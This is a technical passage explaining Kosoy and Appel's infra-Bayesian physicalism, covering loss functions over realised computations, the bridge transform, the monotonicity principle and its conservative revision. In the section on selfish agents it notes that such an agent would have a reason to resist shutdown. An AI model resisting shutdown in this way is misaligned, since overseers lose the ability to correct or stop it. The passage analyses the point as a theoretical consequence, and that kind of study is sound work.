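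Kosoy and Appel instead let the loss depend on which computations the world realises. Their loss function *L* assigns a number to each pair (*y*, α), where *y* is a computational universe and α is the set of universes that the physical facts leave open. α is smaller when the world has computed more. The bridge transform turns each hypothesis into beliefs about such pairs, so the same loss function applies to all hypotheses.

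### The loss of a policy

If we write the published formula out hypothesis by hypothesis, the loss of a policy π is

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta(i)\,\max_{\theta}\sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

Here ζ(*i*) is the weight of hypothesis *i*, and θ ranges over the beliefs that the bridge transform yields for that hypothesis, restricted to pairs consistent with π. The outer sum weights losses as AIXI does, but within each hypothesis the agent assumes the worst-case θ.

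Suppose an agent makes a single decision, to close the door or leave it open. Its loss is 0.1 if it closes the door, 0.8 if it leaves it open, and 1 if the world never runs the agent. On hypothesis A, which has weight 0.75, the physical state records whatever the agent's code returns, so the world must run the code. On hypothesis B, which has weight 0.25, the physical state is the same either way. The code might still be running on B, but the worst case is that it isn't. The two policies therefore have these losses:

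$$\text{close: } 0.75\times0.1+0.25\times1=0.325$$

$$\text{leave open: } 0.75\times0.8+0.25\times1=0.85$$

The whole difference of 0.525 comes from A.

We also need a rule for which pairs are consistent with a policy π. Kosoy and Appel require the agent's code to return what π prescribes, but only on histories in which the world has really computed each earlier action and the agent's computer has reported correct results. Requiring this on every possible history would be simpler, but somebody might run the code on invented memories, for example of having left the door open and watched the corridor burn. If the rule also covered such cases, the agent could never trust its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. The one result they offer in its favour is that consistency depends only on what π does on histories that an agent following π could reach.

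### A selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences. It starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss *L*(*d*) for every complete history *d*, meaning a full sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed time limit. The physicalist version has to handle worlds that realise several histories of the agent, or only the beginning of one. Let *X*(*y*, α) be the set of histories, complete or not, in which the world has realised every one of the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel define

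$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X(y,\alpha)}\;\max_{d\text{ continues }h}L(d)$$

One finds the worst continuation of each history that occurs, then takes the best of these results. The only continuation of a complete history is the history itself.

| Histories that the world realises | Worst continuation of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete copies, with losses 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.2 |
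| One copy cut short, which could have ended with 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The copy cut short and a complete copy with loss 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.7 |

The set *X* also contains the earlier stages of each history, but these never lower the result, because an earlier stage has all the continuations of a later one and usually more. If the world realises none of the agent's actions, the natural convention is to assign the largest possible loss, as in the door example.

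This loss equals the Cartesian one when a world realises exactly one complete history. Kosoy and Appel also prove that translating any ordinary Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis leaves every policy's loss unchanged. The result extends to agents with a computer, provided the other programs on it are independent of what the agent does.

The best-copy rule has an awkward result in the table's first row. Lowering the second copy's loss from 0.9 to 0.3 would not change the minimum, so the agent has no reason to help that copy. Kosoy and Appel admit that the definition is somewhat arbitrary. In a later comment, Kosoy says that one could also add up contributions from different programs, but that taking the minimum seemed less extreme.

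### People out of view, gliders and diamonds

The same method works for a loss that depends on things the agent can't observe. One specifies a set of hidden states, a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and a transition program that computes the next state from the present one, the agent's action and any outside influence. A history now includes the hidden states, and it counts as occurring only if the agent's actions are realised, the observations fit the states, and the world has run the transition program at every step. The loss is again that of the worst continuation of the best history that occurs.

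Suppose somebody starts in the corridor, and the loss is 0 if they get out and 1 if they end up trapped. A world that runs the transition program and computes that they get out has a loss of 0. The transcript program from the camera example only prints pixels, so it never computes what happens to the person. Its history stops at the first state, and its loss is 1 because the person stays trapped in the worst continuation of that history. This is the same loss as in a world where somebody really is trapped. It doesn't distort the agent's choice, because the transcript program's loss is 1 whatever the agent does with the door.

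Kosoy and Appel next consider an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. A cell's state one step later depends on a block of 3 by 3 cells, and its state ten steps later depends on a block of 21 by 21. The relevant programs take such a block and return the later state of its central cell. A region of the grid's history counts as occurring if it includes everything that could have influenced it and the world has run the programs that link its earlier cells to its later ones.

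Let the loss be 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of gliders at step 1,000. If a world simulates one starting pattern that leads to 3 gliders and another that leads to 10, its loss is 1/11, because only the better simulation counts. The loss is the same whether the simulation runs on a laptop or the universe itself is a Life grid. The loss has to concern later steps because the definition leaves the starting pattern free. If it counted gliders at step 0, the agent would get credit for patterns that nobody had ever run.

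An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics to define them. One could use classical physics and identify diamond by its hardness and chemistry, or use quantum mechanics and identify it by its molecular structure. These definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel think neither is the right one. Either theory resembles a cellular automaton with some of its rules left open, so the method for gliders should work for both. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend the method to theories with random events.

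Under this definition, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. That seems wrong if the diamond is meant for jewellery, and an agent designed to make diamonds might fill its computers with simulated ones. Kosoy and Appel treat people in the same way, which is more plausible. They suggest that human values rest on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, and that a loss function could refer to the computations of that theory.

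### Why running more programs can never be worse

Under all these loss functions, realising more computations never raises the loss. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement the monotonicity principle. It follows from the earlier result that the original bridge transform never rules out that a program is running.

In the lamp example, the lamp's colour partly depends on a program's output, so the program is unrealised with probability at most 0.5. A pleasant program might have a loss of 0.3 if it runs and 0.9 if it doesn't. In the worst case, it runs as rarely as the evidence allows, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. A painful program might have a loss of 0.9 if it runs and 0.3 if it doesn't. In the worst case, it always runs, which the transform permits, and the loss is 0.9. This worst-case loss would be the same if the lamp had no connection with the program. The agent can't lower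 it, so it behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't mind whether the program runs.

In general, one can replace any loss function *L* by

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

without changing the loss of any belief that the transform produces. Whenever a belief gives probability to α, another permitted belief moves that probability to the worst α′ inside it. For a fixed *y*, a larger α has more subsets to choose from, so $L_{\max}$ can only stay the same or rise as the world computes less. An agent may start with a loss function that violates the monotonicity principle, but it will act on one that obeys it.

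Kosoy illustrates the constraint with an agent that can have only two experiences: seeing a red room and seeing a green one. The figures below are invented. The first column of losses uses the best-copy rule, and the second subtracts 0.6 from the loss for a red room and 0.3 from the loss for a green one.

| Experiences that the world realises | Best copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Green only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
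| Red only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The agent can prefer red to green or green to red. But "neither" must have the highest loss and "both" the lowest, with ties allowed, so the agent can't prefer seeing nothing to seeing the green room, however horrible that room is.

So for a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy never does harm, even if the copy's life is miserable. Such an agent also has a reason to resist shutdown. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values, and adding a separate world never makes things worse. UDASSA also gives weight to extra copies, but those weights are probabilities and don't imply that the copies are good to have.

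### Can one live with monotonicity?

Most people can imagine a world that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel accept that preferring nothing to such a world seems coherent, and offer four possible responses, in rough order of plausibility.

They think it most likely that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans aren't perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary need for us to be, and people took centuries to stop regarding human minds as special in nature. Kosoy later turned this idea into a proposal for an AI that gives its user a privileged place in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis must specify how the physical state determines the user's actions and observations, and the loss depends on these, so it needn't be monotone. This requires a bridge rule for the user. A simulation with a short bridge rule could therefore mislead the AI again, though Kosoy points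 out that it would also mislead a user who reasoned in the same way. If the simulation hypothesis is false, the AI and the user would then agree but both be wrong.

The next possibility is that the mathematics is wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention an easy repair, which is to keep only the beliefs under which the world computes as little as possible. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, because it conflicts with refinement. The revised theory takes up this idea.

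Another response relies on the agent's uncertainty about death. An agent has never died before, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability that apparent death isn't the end. Suppose death has a loss of 1 if it is the end, but the agent gives a 10 per cent chance to an afterlife with a loss of 0.2. Dying then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the agent would prefer it to a life with a loss of 0.95. This reproduces the preference for death over suffering but misdescribes it, because people who have that preference don't usually change their minds on becoming certain that there is no afterlife.

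The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences. One reader of the post defends something close to this, suggesting that evolution gave people a powerful aversion to intense suffering because suffering usually threatened survival. The wish not to exist would then be a side effect that an ideal agent wouldn't share. This might explain how the preference arose, but it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken.

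Kosoy and Appel also expect that an AI acting on a monotone version of the user's loss function would get nearly optimal results for the user in all probable scenarios. The AI might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but they argue that a great deal must already have gone wrong if those are its only options.

The error can also affect less desperate choices, because it distorts gambles. Suppose the user's losses are 0 for a good future, 0.5 for no future and 1 for a terrible one. The monotone version raises the loss for no future to 1.

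| Option | User's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% good, 50% no future | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 55% good, 45% terrible | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both options offer about an even chance of a good future, but the AI takes the second and the user would have taken the first. Kosoy and Appel call for a more careful analysis. About a year after the original post, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

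### The conservative bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the transform. On Kosoy's informal description, the new version assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The construction starts from the original transform, now called liberal, and has three further steps:

1. Keep only the maximal beliefs, those in which no probability could move to a larger set α without leaving the transform.
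2. Take every function *s* from computational universes to computational universes, replace each *y* by *s*(*y*) in these beliefs, and delete the cases in which *s*(*y*) is not in α.
3. Add all mixtures and limits of the results, and everything obtained by lowering their probabilities.

The second step makes the same substitutions as the original transform's test, so the agent still considers every universe that the facts leave open.

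In the lamp example, the liberal transform allows the program to run with any probability from 0.5 to 1. The conservative transform keeps only the lower end, 0.5. The loss for the pleasant program stays at 0.6, but the loss for the painful one falls from 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The agent can now lower its loss by making the painful program less likely to run. Any loss function on the pairs (*y*, α) can make a difference, including one that counts the average copy or the worst-off copy instead of the best-off.

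An agent with such a loss function also has to be careful about what it thinks, because simulating a person's suffering in full detail realises the suffering, whether in a data centre or in the agent's own reasoning. The agent can still use rough estimates to narrow the person's reaction down to several possibilities without running the whole computation.

Under the revision, learning more can create new possibilities, which never happens under the liberal transform. An example needs only two computational universes, 1 and 2, and one physical state. One agent considers everything possible, and a second agent knows that universe 1 is correct. The second agent's belief is a refinement of the first's.

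| Belief | Pairs allowed by the liberal transform | Pairs with the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is possible | (1, {1}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Universe 1 is correct | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

In the first row, the conservative transform discards the pairs with {1} and {2} because the larger set {1, 2} is available. In the second row, {1, 2} is not available, because if the facts left universe 2 open, the function that maps both universes to 2 would produce a case in which 2 is correct, and the belief excludes that case. The pair (1, {1}) is therefore missing from the first row of the last column and present in the second, even though the second agent has only gained information.

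Suppose the loss is 1 if the computation is realised and 0 if it is not. With the liberal transform, the agent that considers everything possible and the agent that knows universe 1 is correct both have a worst-case loss of 1. With the conservative transform, the first agent has a loss of 0, and learning that universe 1 is correct raises it to 1. The first agent meant to rule nothing out, but the conservative transform makes this belief equivalent to complete confidence that physics and computation are unconnected.

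Moving to a finer description can have the same effect. When the agent knows only the lamp's colours, the conservative transform assigns probability 0.5 to the program running. If the agent then finds the memory cell that stores the program's output, that probability rises to 1, and the loss for the painful program rises from 0.6 to 0.9. People react similarly to bad news, so this isn't obviously irrational. But it weakens the main guarantee of worst-case reasoning, that an agent whose set of beliefs contains the truth will do at least as well as its worst case. Under a more detailed description of the truth, the loss may now exceed that worst case.

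### What physicalist agents can learn

Physicalist agents still have no regret bound. In Filan's interview, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse learning when an agent can't assume that its environment is among its hypotheses. Some bounds exist for Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents. For example, Kosoy notes that a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options is enough to get a bound if there are finitely many hypotheses and time divides into episodes that don't affect one another. In the year after the original post, Kosoy worked mainly on simpler problems of repeated choice and made little progress on the physicalist theory.

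Kosoy thinks that even with the conservative transform, evidence alone can't make an agent confident that a program isn't running. A guarantee for an agent that dislikes some computation would therefore have to rely partly on the agent's prior.

Kosoy has since proposed a definition of successful learning that concerns mathematics instead of physics. Physical experiments can lead into traps, whereas an agent with enough computing power can repeat a calculation as often as it likes. The proposed agent has a training phase, in which a learning program runs calculations on a simulator and then writes a second program, and a deployment phase, in which the second program deals with the outside world. Averaged over *N* stages with increasing training time, the agent's loss may exceed that of the best available policy by at most

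$$p\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)$$

where *p* is the highest probability the agent's beliefs allow for its own existence, Θ is the true hypothesis about mathematics, and ε must tend to zero as *N* grows. The factor *p* prevents an agent from meeting the standard merely because it is unlikely to exist. The agent may need to choose its calculations at random, since in a worst-case theory a predictable sample could be misleading at exactly the points it covers. This is a criterion for learning, without a proof that any particular algorithm meets it.

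The criterion also ignores the side effects of calculations during training, including any suffering in the simulations. Kosoy argues that unlimited experimentation would be impossible if these side effects counted, and that one should judge an agent by its decisions and not by how it reaches them. But a loss function defined on realised computations also applies to computations inside the agent. One suggested compromise is to exempt a single trusted computer and count suffering everywhere else.
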